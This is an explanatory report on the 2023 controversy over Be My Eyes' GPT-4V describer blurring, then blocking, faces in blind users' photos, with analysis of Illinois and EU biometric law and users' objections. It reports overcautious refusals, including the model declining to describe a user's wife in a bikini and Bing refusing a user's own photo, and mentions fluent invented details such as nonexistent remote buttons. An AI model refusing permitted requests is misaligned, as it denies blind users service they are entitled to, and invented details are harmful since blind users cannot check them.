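# Be My Eyes, OpenAI and the 2023 dispute over describing faces to blind users

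## The app, the model and the first blurring of faces

Be My Eyes is a free app that connects blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers, who look through the user's phone camera and say what they see. In 2023 the Danish company behind the app worked with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on a tool that uses an AI model instead of a volunteer to describe photos. The first testers could ask about almost anything in a picture, including what people looked like. Within a few months the tool began blurring the faces in their photos, and for about a week in September the app rejected whole photos that contained people. Blind users objected that the companies were withholding what any sighted person sees at a glance. OpenAI and Be My Eyes cited privacy law, the model's ability to recognise people and the risk of bias. The resulting rule lets the app describe people but not name them.

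### The app and its testers

The app launched in January 2015. In a July 2023 speech, printed as *Artificial Intelligence Directed by the Blind* (2024), its then chief executive, Mike Buckley, said it had more than half a million blind and low-vision users and 6.7 million volunteers, and that more than 90 percent of calls succeeded. Still, some users had told the company that they sometimes did not call because they did not want to talk to a stranger; one woman mentioned that her kitchen might be messy. Others did not want to take up a volunteer whom someone else might need more. An automatic describer would address both worries.

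The descriptions came from GPT-4V (GPT-4 with vision), the OpenAI model that takes images as well as text. According to OpenAI's page about the partnership, *Be My Eyes*, a few Be My Eyes employees began the first trials in early February 2023. In March, Be My Eyes announced the tool under the name Virtual Volunteer and said that a small group of its users was already testing it. Testers took a photo or shared one from elsewhere on the phone, and the app sent it to OpenAI's model. The model returned a text description, which the phone's screen reader spoke aloud. Testers could ask further questions about the same picture or call a volunteer to check the answer.

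The pilot ran from March to early August with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). (A system card is a developer's report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards.) By early July the testers had run more than 7,000 sessions, and they argued about the results first in a WhatsApp group and then on Slack. They also disliked the name Virtual Volunteer, and in July Buckley announced a new one, Be My AI. Be My Eyes began admitting people from its waiting list on 14 August, as it had promised a week earlier in *Introducing* (2023). The tool had not yet been generally released, but 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day by September, so the restriction now affected thousands of people instead of a couple of hundred.

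### Detecting, describing and identifying a face

Suppose a blind man photographs a family lunch, with a woman at the end of the table. Face detection finds that the picture contains a face and locates it in a small rectangle near the top right. Face description tells him that the woman has short grey hair and round glasses and is laughing. Face identification gives her name, Ruth.

A photo of Ruth doesn't contain her name, so a system can name her only if it already has a link between her face and her identity. That link may be a stored faceprint (a set of measurements that can be used to recognise someone), or it may come from training on many pictures of the same person. GPT-4 could recognise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, from its training, but not people with few pictures online, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*. The model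 could therefore describe Ruth at the family lunch but not name her. The man who took the photo wants to know how the people at lunch looked, and he probably already knows who came.

A company can restrict any of this at different points. Blurring obscures Ruth's face before the model describes the photo, so the man still hears about the table and her dress. Blocking withholds the whole photo from the model because it contains a person, so he hears no description. In a refusal, the model receives the intact photo, but its developer has trained it to decline certain questions, such as who the woman is.

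### What testers heard at first

Jonathan Mosen, a blind podcaster in New Zealand, was an early tester. He recorded a long demonstration around the end of March 2023 (a ready meal in it has a best-before date of 4 April). He pointed his phone at the middle of his studio and asked for a description. The tool described a grey carpet, a bookshelf on the left, a microphone on a stand and a folding chair. When he asked what was on the right-hand shelf, the items it listed included a stuffed animal he knew nothing about. He asked for more detail, and it described a green frog with a white belly on the second shelf from the top. He then took roughly the same picture with Seeing AI, Microsoft's established app for blind users, and got "Probably a chair in front of a door."

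Older apps did not take follow-up questions. Seeing AI had turned a diagram of loudspeaker positions into a list of unconnected angles, whereas the new tool explained that the diagram showed three layouts and how they differed. The tool also made mistakes in fluent language. It said that Mosen's television remote had number keys, which it did not, and gave a meal company's street address that he had good reason to doubt. He still said that he would feel a real loss if someone took the tool away.

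On a later trip, Mosen used it to find out what was in the dispensers in a hotel bathroom. A blind guest can't tell shampoo from conditioner by touch alone when the bottles have the same shape. Mosen described the experience to Kashmir Hill of The New York Times, and Firstpost repeated the account.

Neither the demonstration nor the hotel story includes a description of a face. In a holiday photo of a raven at the Tower of London, the tool described two people in the background only as walking. The evidence that testers got more than this comes from a discussion under AppleVis' *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023), on its website for blind users of Apple products. A beta tester who posted there as Andy Lane recalled that the early descriptions of faces had been very detailed and had even covered emotion. He had been "really upset" when they stopped.

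### How the blurring worked

Before the model describes a photo, two other programs find and blur the faces. The first, a detector, scans the photo and returns the position of each face, usually as a rectangle. It needs no information about who anyone is. The second obscures the pixels inside each rectangle. A common method replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it, over an area wide enough that eyes, mouth and glasses blend into a smear of skin colour. The model then receives the altered photo and describes the rest, such as clothes, posture, furniture and printed words.

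The averaging destroys the face's detail before the image reaches the model, so a user cannot talk the model into describing the face, as people sometimes can when a model refuses. The method blurs every detected face, whether it belongs to a stranger on a train, the user's late mother in an old print or the user in a selfie. A face that the detector misses reaches the model unblurred.

Lane is the source for the claim that photos were blurred before Be My AI's model received them. On 26 August 2023 he wrote on AppleVis that the photo "is pre blurred before it even gets to the AI", and elsewhere in the discussion he said this happened at OpenAI's end, outside the control of Be My Eyes. Be My Eyes confirmed part of this in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), posted on 18 September, where it wrote that OpenAI's engine "may blur faces or omit facial descriptions". This attributes the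 problem to OpenAI but does not establish whether the blurring happened before the model received the photo. A user who hears nothing about a face also cannot tell whether the model received a blurred face or received a clear one and left it out of the description. In early September another tester compared photos already saved on his phone with photos taken inside the app. He first thought that only the photos taken in the app were blurred, but then corrected himself and reported that faces in the saved photos were blurred too.

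The closest written confirmation comes from Microsoft, whose Bing chatbot also ran on GPT-4. Microsoft's *The basics of Copilot in Bing* (2024) describes the same order, with software blurring the faces in an uploaded image before the image goes to the model. The software tries to blur every face, and the chatbot may then describe a person as having a blurred face. Microsoft also blurred faces on Azure, the service through which it rents OpenAI's models to other companies. In De Angeli's *Azure GPT endpoints with vision capabilities have faces in the image blurred* (2025), a developer asked whether he could turn the blurring off, and a Microsoft moderator replied that it was a deliberate privacy step before the model's analysis. This evidence makes Lane's account likely but does not prove it, because Microsoft was describing its own systems.

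### Buckley's demonstration and the date

On 6 July 2023 Buckley spoke at the convention of the National Federation of the Blind, a large membership organisation of blind Americans. The audience included Mosen and the federation's president, Mark Riccobono, who he said were both testers. Buckley first asked the audience to smile and photographed the room. The part of the description recorded in the transcript mentions business casual clothes and a relaxed atmosphere, but not smiles. Then he asked Riccobono to stand up. The tool described a man in a suit and tie near a podium with a microphone, possibly a presenter or speaker, but did not describe his face.

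Buckley returned to this picture a few minutes later while discussing the tool's faults. He told the audience that the system had "blurred out his face", and asked how anyone could use such a tool on social media, or to hear about the grandchildren on a holiday card. He thought blind people would probably have to lobby regulators to make the tool work for them as it does for sighted people. Buckley was the company's chief executive, and his public complaint about a restriction in the product he was presenting fits Lane's claim that Be My Eyes had not chosen the blurring.

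The blurring had begun by 6 July, the date of Buckley's speech, but how much earlier it began is less certain. In August Lane wrote that he had used the test version since March or April, before the blurring started, which would allow a date in the spring. His own earlier comments conflict with that. Under a podcast that AppleVis published on 4 May, he was still saying that he would love to join the test and had no contacts. If he did hear faces described, it was after 4 May, and the blurring began in the nine weeks between that day and the speech. A tester who joined in August supports this reading, since he complained that the new restriction had taken away something he had heard in the podcast. The start of the range remains uncertain because the evidence for it comes from forum posts written from memory.

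### Hill's report and the blur in Bing

The matter reached a general audience on 18 July 2023, when The New York Times published Hill's report on OpenAI's worries about faces. Mosen was the report's main source. He called the tool "extraordinary", according to ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities*, and gave Hill an example from social media. A picture's existing description mentioned a happy-looking woman with blond hair. The new tool gave more detail, starting with her dark blue shirt, and Mosen could ask it questions. He was disappointed when, shortly before he talked to Hill, the app stopped giving him information about people's faces. A message said that they had been obscured for privacy reasons. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, confirmed the restriction to Hill and gave privacy as one of the reasons.

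Later summaries of the report differ on what the tool could still do. ID Tech Wire wrote that OpenAI had changed it to identify only public figures. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI masked faces and did not let GPT-4 process them, but that the tool still described the surroundings. The Decoder's account is the better one. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* makes clear that Agarwal had told Hill the model could recognise people prominent enough to have a Wikipedia page, and ID Tech Wire seems to have mistaken this ability for a setting in the app. The Decoder's account also fits Mosen's experience, because a tool that still named famous people by their faces would have had to receive those faces unblurred.

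Hill found the same practice at Microsoft, which had early access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft was adding image uploads to its Bing chatbot that month, as it announced in *Bing Chat Enterprise announced, multimodal Visual Search rolling out to Bing Chat* (2023). Users who gave Bing a picture of a person saw a notice that it would blur the image for privacy. According to The Decoder, the chatbot then suggested ways to find out who the person was, through Google Images, social media or a reverse image search. Google's chatbot, Bard, blocked pictures of people altogether by deleting them.

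Blurring a face in Bing might not prevent identification, because the model could still compare the rest of the picture with public images on the internet. Microsoft gives the example of a famous basketball player on a court, whom the chatbot may be able to name from the number and colour of the jersey and the hoop in the background. Blurring could also remove the smile of a private person whom the model could not have named anyway.

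## Why OpenAI restricted what the model said about people

OpenAI explained the blurring mainly through Agarwal, its policy researcher, in Hill's report. The company worried that the model would name famous people, attach wrong names to others and pass judgement on people's gender or emotions. Hill added that the law in places such as Illinois and Europe requires companies to get consent before using someone's faceprint. Most of these reasons concern naming people, so they less clearly justify withholding a plain description of a face.

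### Names, wrong names and guesses about emotion

Agarwal told Hill that the model's abilities were unsurprising, since it had learned from images and text collected from the internet. News sites repeatedly publish Altman's picture next to his name, so a model trained on those pages can learn to connect the two.

The model could also get names wrong. Agarwal said that it might invent a name for someone "on the threshold of being famous", or give one well-known technology executive the name of another. A blind user cannot catch such a mistake by looking again, and it may harm the person in the picture, for example if the app says that the man across the aisle is a notorious criminal. The model had also invented buttons on Mosen's remote control, but that kind of error does not damage anyone's reputation, and the app dealt with it through disclaimers.

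These are good reasons to stop the model from naming people, but weak reasons to keep it from describing Ruth's grey hair and her laugh at the family lunch, because the model did not have her name and the man who took the photo had not asked for it.

The worry about gender and emotion does apply to description. Tatiana Rice, a lawyer at the Future of Privacy Forum, explained on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's podcast that emotion software might detect a smile and associate it with a 95 percent chance that the person is happy. Exam-monitoring software may treat darting eyes as a sign of cheating. In both cases the software draws a conclusion from something visible, and that conclusion may be false, since people also smile for cameras and look around when they are nervous. A model could mention Ruth's smile without saying she is happy. Blurring hides the smile too, which is more than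 this worry requires.

Some testers noticed similar caution about gender. On AppleVis in late August, Amir Soleimani complained that Be My AI tended to write "the person" on the left or right and gave a gender only when he asked. In July, though, it had described Riccobono as a man. Soleimani also quoted a Mastodon user who thought the blurring had little to do with privacy and suspected that the companies feared legal consequences if the model got someone's ethnic background or expression wrong. Agarwal had told Hill something similar about expressions a month earlier.

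OpenAI had not settled on a permanent rule, and Agarwal said it was still working out how to handle these problems before a wide release. It was considering an opt-out for well-known people, like the one Google offered for its celebrity recognition tool. She also wanted to hear from the public, and said OpenAI would be "very on board" if people did not want any of it.

### Clearview AI and PimEyes

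Agarwal contrasted the model with Clearview AI and PimEyes, two companies whose products search for faces. A face search engine collects pictures from the web, computes a faceprint for each face and stores it with a link to the page where the picture appeared. When a customer submits a photo of a stranger, the software computes its faceprint, looks for the closest ones in its database and returns their links. One picture on a school website may be enough to find a private person. GPT-4V had no such database and could produce only names it had learned in training.

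Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void*, an NPR story from August 2025, shows how differently Clearview AI and PimEyes fared under Illinois law. Clearview, which is popular with police forces, had collected billions of facial images without consent and agreed to a settlement worth $51 million. PimEyes withdrew its service from Illinois, but the lawyer Brandon Wise found pictures of Illinois residents among the nearly three billion images in its database and sued. His firm looked for the company or its chief executive in Tbilisi, Dubai and Belize, and found neither. The case was dropped after almost two years.

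OpenAI could not avoid a lawsuit in that way. It has a known address in San Francisco and a great deal of money, so it faces more legal pressure than PimEyes, even though OpenAI's model was far worse at finding strangers. Other large American companies had already become cautious. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021 after a lawsuit over biometric privacy, and Hill wrote that a public release of OpenAI's feature would push the boundaries of what such companies considered acceptable.

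### What the Illinois law covers

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. The definition excludes photographs, demographic data, and "physical descriptions such as height, weight, hair color, or eye color". The act separately defines biometric information as information based on an identifier and used to identify someone.

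Before a private company collects either kind of data, it must tell the person in writing that it is collecting the data, why, and how long it will keep it. It must also get the person's written release, which since 2024 can be an electronic signature. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue. The law sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The Illinois Supreme Court has ruled that a plaintiff need not show any loss beyond the violation itself.

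This right to sue makes BIPA unusual. By August 2025, 23 states had passed or expanded laws on biometric data, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported by Michigan Public. Most of those laws leave enforcement to the state's attorney general.

At the family lunch, the man sends a photograph and receives a physical description. BIPA seems to cover neither, because its definition of a biometric identifier excludes both. OpenAI's legal risk therefore depends on whether the model scans the geometry of Ruth's face in order to write that she has round glasses.

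### Whether a description requires a faceprint

OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-4V. Models of this type usually divide a picture into small patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers, which a language model uses to write the description. The patches showing Ruth's face go through the same steps as those showing the tablecloth, and no step needs to store a separate record of her face for comparison with other faces. If GPT-4V works this way, it can describe her without making a faceprint in the ordinary sense.

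A plaintiff's lawyer could answer that the numbers must contain some information about the face, because otherwise the model could not mention the glasses. In Altman's case, they contained enough for the model to produce his name.

Courts have not let companies use BIPA's exclusion of photographs to protect faceprints made from them. In Patel v. Facebook (2019), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed users to sue over face templates that Facebook had made from uploaded pictures. A company's promise not to identify anyone may not be enough either. In Hazlitt v. Apple (2020), users sued over software in Apple's Photos app that groups pictures by face. Apple argued that it did not use the scans to identify people, but a federal court in Illinois let the case continue because BIPA applies to data that could identify someone, however the company uses it. A higher court later vacated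 that judgment on other grounds.

The best precedent for OpenAI came a year after the blurring. *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Ninth Circuit, 2024) concerned Clayton Zellmer, who had never used Facebook but whose friends had uploaded photos of him. Facebook's software cropped each face it found in a photo and converted it into a string of numbers, which Facebook called a face signature. It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had turned on face recognition, then deleted the signature whether or not it found a match. Facebook had no template for Zellmer, so it could not name him.

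The court held that even a scan of face geometry falls outside BIPA if it cannot identify a person. Zellmer pointed out that a face signature could predict age and gender and came with the coordinates of the face in the photo. The judges replied that gender only narrows the possibilities to about half the population. The software had matched Zellmer to a woman. The coordinates gave the face's position in the photo but did not identify the person.

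The same reasoning would help OpenAI. The detector that blurs faces also returns only their positions, so the blurring should not violate BIPA. And if an estimate of age and gender does not identify anyone, a remark about short grey hair does not either.

In *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, the law professor Goldman (2024) argued that the judges had confused data that identifies a person with data that someone can use to identify a person. An earlier Illinois case, Rivera v. Google, had used the second, broader test. Companies routinely combine data, and Facebook could have matched Zellmer's face signature with a caption that gave his name. The same could happen in Be My AI if the man at lunch typed that the woman at the end of the table was Ruth. Goldman also noted that the Ninth Circuit is not the leading authority on an Illinois statute, so other courts may decline to follow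 the decision.

Describing a private person like Ruth probably does not by itself violate BIPA. The question is harder for a public figure whom the model can recognise, even if OpenAI trains it not to give the name. All of the rulings above concern software built to match faces, so a court would have to decide how far they apply to a model that describes whole scenes.

### Consent from people in the picture

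If a court found that the model made faceprints, OpenAI would have had no practical way to comply. The user's agreement to the app's terms would not cover the other people in the photo, and a blind user could not realistically collect written releases from all of them, for example from everyone in a train carriage before asking which seats are free.

The lower court in Zellmer's case ruled for Facebook in 2022 because it thought requiring consent from strangers was "patently unreasonable". OpenAI could still have relied on that view in 2023. The Ninth Circuit rejected it in 2024, noting that BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" data and so covers people who have no dealings with the company. The same appeal did, however, allow companies to argue that data must be able to identify someone.

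Several AppleVis users suggested the simpler solution of processing faces without saving the data. BIPA might not allow this, because its consent rule applies when a company collects or captures an identifier, even if it stores nothing. The judges in Zellmer's case did not decide whether Facebook's almost immediate deletion would have made a difference.

Processing face data on the phone gives a company better legal protection. In Barnett v. Apple, an Illinois appeals court ruled in December 2022 that Apple had not collected its customers' face data, because the data stayed on their iPhones. Be My AI sent its photos to OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could not have used this defence.

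### How the damages could add up

The risk looked especially large in 2023. That February, the Illinois Supreme Court decided *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.*, a case about a restaurant manager, Latrina Cothron, who had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay stubs and use a work computer. The court ruled four to three that she had a new claim every time the company scanned her finger without consent. The dissenting judges thought a company could obtain the same fingerprint only once. White Castle estimated that damages for up to 9,500 current and former workers could exceed $17 billion.

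The majority softened this a little by saying that damages appeared to be discretionary and that nothing in BIPA suggested the legislature had wanted to destroy a business. But the judges left any change in the law to the legislature, and on 18 July, the day Hill's report appeared, they refused to rehear the case.

As an illustration, if 1 percent of the 25,000 daily descriptions that OpenAI reported for September violated BIPA, there would be 250 violations a day. At $1,000 each, the companies would owe $250,000 a day, or about $91 million over a year. At the higher rate of $5,000, they would owe $1.25 million a day. They might also owe nothing, if describing a face does not involve scanning its geometry. The app was free and still in testing, but a planned release in ChatGPT would multiply the number of photos.

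In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method. If the same 250 people appeared in the photos every day for a year, total damages at the lower rate would fall from $91 million to $250,000. On 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court extended the limit to cases already pending when the legislature passed it. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026) summarises the court's reasoning that the amendment affected only damages, not what counts as a violation. A mistake therefore costs much less than it did when OpenAI began to blur faces, but companies still need consent for a faceprint.

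### The European rules

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes a similar distinction. Article 4 defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. Article 9 prohibits using such data to uniquely identify a person, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Recital 51, in the regulation's preamble, adds that photographs count as biometric data only when processed by a specific technical means that can identify a person or confirm their identity.

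In its 2020 guidelines on video devices, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, discussed a shop that uses a camera to estimate customers' age and gender and choose advertisements for them. The board does not treat this as biometric processing under Article 9 if the system only sorts people into categories and makes no template that could identify them. The same reasoning seems to apply to a description of Ruth's hair and glasses.

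A photo of a recognisable person is personal data under the GDPR, so OpenAI needs a legal basis for processing it and must limit how long it keeps it. Article 9 also protects information that reveals ethnic origin, religion or health, and a detailed description of a person may include any of these. These rules give OpenAI reason to handle photos carefully and be wary of some inferences, but they do not prohibit every description of a face.

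### Which laws the companies named

Neither company tied the blurring to a particular statute in its public explanations. In the Deccan Herald, the reference to Illinois and Europe is Hill's, and Agarwal's quoted remarks don't mention any law. In September Be My Eyes cited "legitimate privacy considerations". In a passage that David Redmond quoted for the Irish sight-loss charity Vision Ireland, the company also wrote that it and OpenAI had to follow an "emerging patchwork of national and international laws", but it didn't name any of those laws there.

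Lane gave a more specific explanation on 26 August, when he wrote on AppleVis that the restriction "came directly from a ruling in Connecticut" against storing and processing faces. He didn't name the court, date or parties, and the ruling remains unconfirmed. He may have been thinking of Connecticut's privacy act, which took effect on 1 July 2023, five days before Buckley's speech. The act requires consent for biometric data, but it excludes data generated from a photograph unless the purpose is to identify a specific person. A month later, in *Exciting news! Be My Eyes is going live with Be My AI* (Lane, 2023), he mentioned only "legal issues around describing faces".

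Lane also explained why a law in one state would affect a tester in New Zealand. He wrote that OpenAI could not guarantee that photos from Connecticut would stay off its servers, so it had temporarily blocked face processing for everyone. BIPA would pose the same problem, since a photo does not show whether the person in it lives in Illinois.

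## Blind users' objections and the September 2023 block

Blind users were still arguing about the blurring when it stopped. On 8 September 2023 an AppleVis user called Indra reported that Be My AI had just described the faces in a picture. It described the nephew of another user, Michael, as holding a dog and having a beautiful smile. Neither company had announced the change, and Lane, the long-standing tester, later wrote that Be My Eyes had not known about it beforehand. Microsoft's Bing chatbot still blurred faces, so the change did not affect every product built on GPT-4.

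The descriptions lasted less than four days.

### From the placeholder to the return

On the evening of 11 September Michael went back to the photo of his nephew. Be My AI told him that he had provided a placeholder with the words "This image was blocked because it may contain sensitive content", and that there was no actual picture to describe. The same photos had worked a few hours earlier.

The odd wording suggests that the block was a program running between the app and the model. When it detected a person, it apparently replaced the photo with an image of a printed warning, which the model then described like any other image. The man at the family lunch would now have heard about a placeholder instead of the table and Ruth's dress.

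The warning also misled people. John H, whose blocked photo showed a graduation ceremony, checked whether a new setting in iOS 17 was responsible. A user called Tree shared a picture of Prince Harry from Facebook and at first thought it must show him naked.

The tool still described some photos of people. Martin reported on AppleVis that it described a framed picture of Michael Jackson on his wall, people on his television and a photo of himself at the gym, but blocked similar pictures. Quinton Williams's friend in Canada got a full description of three people taking a selfie at night, which made users wonder whether the block depended on location. Martin turned off Wi-Fi and a location setting, and two of his photos worked. Michael tried the same and also used a VPN, which makes a phone appear to be somewhere else, but his photos stayed blocked. A detector that missed some faces would explain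 these results better than a rule about location, since the friend in Canada also had some photos blocked.

By 15 September the message had changed. Michael wrote on AppleVis that it now cited a face or person detected in the photo as the reason. He thought this was at least more accurate.

Be My Eyes published its statement on Monday 18 September. The next morning Indra tried two photos and heard a description of a family of five outside a restaurant, including a teal headscarf and the neon sign behind them. Lane confirmed within half an hour that face descriptions should be back.

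One copy of the AppleVis discussion gives dozens of posts the same time, 20:18 on 11 September, so these dates need some checking. Redmond, writing for Vision Ireland in the week of the statement, independently places the start of the block in the previous week, the statement on Monday and the return on the following morning. Episode 249 of Mosen's podcast, Living Blindfully, is also consistent with these dates. Mosen recorded it after Apple's event of 12 September, while the app was still blocking photos. A listener, Peggy Kern, recalled the same order of events: faces were blurred when she joined, then described for a few days, and then whole photos were blocked.

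### The statement of 18 September

In its statement, Be My Eyes sided with the users. It called the missing descriptions "frustrating and disappointing" and said that they made it hard for blind people to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos and social media. The company wanted only "basic facial and human descriptions", not identification, which it said raised complicated legal issues that would take longer to resolve.

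This was a sensible request, since most of OpenAI's stated worries were about names. But a description can sometimes identify a person without naming them. One AppleVis user, mr grieves, had lost his sight fairly recently and remembered what his relatives looked like. When Be My AI described a family gathering on the day before his wedding, he could work out who everyone was, even though it named nobody.

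Redmond had a less comfortable experience when the tool gave him someone's name without his asking. He wrote that it was not designed to do this, but added, "It recognises faces." His example doesn't show whether the name came from the face or from something else in the picture, but it illustrates why OpenAI could not simply rely on users to ask only for descriptions.

Be My Eyes also warned that the app might fail on photos of people or refuse some of them, and called such failures unintended consequences of its search for a solution. The warning came a week late. "Unintended" also doesn't fit the block very well, because by then someone had rewritten the message to give a detected face as the reason. Perhaps the company meant that nobody had wanted this result, even if someone had chosen the method that caused it.

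### Seeing a face and uploading it

The central objection was about equal access. Kern recalled Mosen's argument on Living Blindfully that sighted people look at faces in pictures all the time, so blind people should be able to hear about them. Mosen added that blind people in Illinois should have the information too, even if the state's biometric privacy law was why OpenAI was being cautious.

However, a sighted person's glance leaves no copy, whereas Be My AI sent the photo to a company's server. Under Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2023), users agreed that third parties could process, analyse and store it in the United States, and that Be My Eyes could use it to develop AI products. Ruth had not agreed to any of this. She can notice a man looking at her across the table and ask him to stop, but she would have much more trouble finding out what had happened to a photo of her.

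But Be My Eyes had been sending pictures of bystanders over the internet since 2015. A volunteer on a video call could describe Ruth's face in as much detail as the user liked. In its notice about the new terms, Be My Eyes (2023) told users that it recorded and stored those video streams. If Ruth's lack of consent were enough to forbid the model from describing her, it would also be a reason to forbid a volunteer from doing so, and nobody proposed that.

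Unlike a volunteer, the model may be able to recognize the faces of thousands of public figures, and it handles far more photos. A court might also treat its analysis as a face scan. These differences support strict rules on names and storage more than a ban on description.

In *Up to a Limit?* (2018), Tousif Ahmed, Apu Kapadia and colleagues surveyed 62 people, and then held nine interviews, about assistive devices that tell visually impaired users about the people nearby, including their age, gender, clothes and expressions. Bystanders were willing to share some kinds of personal information, and would share more with stronger assurances about security and more control over how the device shared it. The sample was small, and people may react differently to a real camera than to a survey question. Still, the result suggests that bystanders care about what happens to the information as well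 as about what the blind person learns, and blurring faces gave them no control over the rest of the photo.

Redmond compared the problem with taking a guide dog in a taxi. He wrote that people have accepted for years that a blind passenger's right to travel with the dog outweighs the driver's objection to having an animal in the car. He thought that neither society nor the law had decided whether a blind person's right to an accurate description outweighs the wishes of someone who doesn't want software to analyse their face.

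The comparison helps explain why a third party's objection is not automatically decisive. But it fits bystanders badly, because a taxi driver, unlike a person sitting on a train, has chosen to serve the public. Mosen relied on this point elsewhere in episode 249, when a listener suggested that Lyft drivers, who use their own cars, should learn in advance about a passenger's guide dog. He replied that they provide a service to the public and must not discriminate. Be My Eyes and OpenAI are in the driver's position in the dispute about faces, and they could owe blind users an equal service even if Ruth does not owe anyone her photo.

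### Paternalism

Kevin, a listener in Malaysia, made a different complaint in a letter he wrote to Living Blindfully with some help from AI. He called the restriction "paternalistic moral policing" by technology companies. He argued that blind people are as capable as anyone else of using sensitive information with discretion. He feared that the same attitude could spread to other tools, such as audio description of nudity in films.

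Some evidence supports his view of blind people's discretion. In *"I am uncomfortable sharing what I can't see"*, Akter, Dosono, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) surveyed 155 visually impaired people about showing pictures to human helpers. When a picture contained other people, participants worried more about those people's privacy than about their own.

Kevin's charge is weaker as an account of OpenAI's motives. A paternalistic rule restricts people for their own good, whereas OpenAI said it was protecting the people in the photos, and itself from legal trouble. The blurring also affected sighted users of Bing. By 13 September the Bing chatbot was refusing outright to describe one of Michael's own photos, on the grounds that it could describe only images publicly available on the web. The rule affected blind users very differently, however, because a sighted person could still look at a photo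 that Bing refused.

The word "paternalism" better describes another of the tool's limits. Michael wrote on AppleVis that a few days before the block, he had asked for a closer description of a photo of his wife in a bikini, and the model had cited the privacy of the person in the photo. He said his wife, who was sitting next to him, laughed and said she would not have posed on a beach if she had wanted privacy.

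That was a refusal by the model, unrelated to the September block, but users often discussed the two together. This makes it easy to overstate how many blind people defended the restrictions on faces, because most of those who urged restraint were talking about adult content. Paul Martz, for instance, feared that everyone could lose the technology over one news story about a child using the app to look at a magazine. Martin told people who wanted explicit pictures described to build their own app, but he was furious about losing descriptions of faces.

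The clearest dissent on faces came from a user called LaBoheme, who wrote on AppleVis on 17 September that the issue "has nothing to do with your rights" and depended only on the technology and the people behind it. LaBoheme claimed to take no position on what the AI should do, and mainly wanted others to stop getting excited and then frustrated. LaBoheme argued that the tool had never described faces fully, and that anyone who doubted this should ask it about eyebrows, eyelids or the shape of a chin. Martin replied that it had answered such questions for him about a week earlier.

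LaBoheme had a point about rights, since none of the users identified a law that entitled them to face descriptions. But most were making a moral claim, which does not depend on law, about what a company should offer when it builds a tool for blind people. Another user, Ekaj, who was new to the app, was not very bothered, thanked Be My Eyes for explaining and expected the problem to take time to fix.

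### Wedding photos and selfies

Much of the anger came from people who had recently begun to enjoy photos. Tree and her boyfriend, who are both blind and live in different countries, had been sending each other selfies. He sent a photo of his new haircut, and she sent pictures of herself at the beach. She wrote on AppleVis that when the block began, it felt as if someone had gouged her eyes out in her sleep. Be My AI blocked her photo of a funnel cake because she was holding it, though it described the same photo well when she opened it in WhatsApp. Michael and his wife had been going through photos of their honeymoon and holidays.

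After the success of the family gathering, mr grieves had also looked forward to using the tool on his wedding photos, since he was nervous about feeling left out. When he came home from the wedding, the descriptions were blocked. After they returned, he finally learned why someone had captioned one picture "Wow!" He could have asked his sighted wife, but he wrote that it was not the same thing.

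Guests in a wedding photo never agreed to the analysis, so the objection about bystanders still applies, even if few of them would mind. The objection does not apply to a selfie like Kern's, which she took to hear how an outfit looked, because only her consent mattered.

Exempting selfies is difficult because the app cannot tell from a photo alone that the woman in it is Kern. To check, it would have to compare her face with a stored faceprint, which is what the privacy laws regulate. The alternative, which Be My Eyes chose in its new terms, is to take the user's word for it. Under those terms, people who submit their own picture consent to its processing.

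### Deleting the photos after use

As a compromise, some users proposed describing the face and then deleting the picture. Kevin credited the idea to Mosen. On AppleVis, Williams suggested that OpenAI could give Be My Eyes a separate identifier, so that it could treat the app's requests differently from ordinary GPT-4 queries and not store the images.

Deleting photos might not satisfy the Illinois law, but it would serve bystanders' practical interests, because a company cannot leak a photo it no longer has, train a model on it or hand it to the police. Be My Eyes (2024) acknowledged that it had kept encrypted images partly to comply with requests from law enforcement.

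The companies' new terms in September 2023 had users agree to storage and broad reuse of their data. The following May, an AppleVis user asked about this in a thread on opting out of model training. In *Be My Eyes and privacy*, blindpk (2024) understood the policy to mean that the underlying models could learn from users' images and text, and that users could not opt out. In July 2024 Be My Eyes promised to stop sharing photos for training, except in tests with separate permission, and to set a time limit for deleting images by January 2025.

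Be My Eyes' *Privacy Policy* (2026) allows the AI provider to use a photo only to answer the user's query. Be My Eyes itself still stores photos, and users can ask it to delete them. The policy therefore gives the users most of what they proposed for the AI provider, but it doesn't guarantee that a photo will be deleted once it has been described.

### Who was to blame

Redmond said that arguments in Facebook groups grew very heated and that some people blamed Be My Eyes. He thought the anger was partly justified but had become "a bit irrational". Mosen defended the company on Living Blindfully. He had contacted Buckley, who was in constant touch with OpenAI, and he told listeners that Be My Eyes was not complicit in the restriction and did not think it was a good idea.

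Buckley's public complaint in July and the similar limits in Bing support this. But a company can oppose a restriction and still have prepared badly for it. Soleimani asked on AppleVis what the two teams had been doing for months. He thought they must have known what an app for blind people needed, and asked whether Be My Eyes could have requested a different kind of access to GPT-4. He thought calling this a beta test was too generous.

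Lane answered that Be My Eyes was a tiny part of a much larger change and had little say in it. That excuses the company for the block, but the company itself chose to build the tool on a single supplier's model. A week after descriptions of faces returned, another user, Zachary, wrote that blind people should not depend on one company for such a service and that he hoped for open models that could run privately on a phone.

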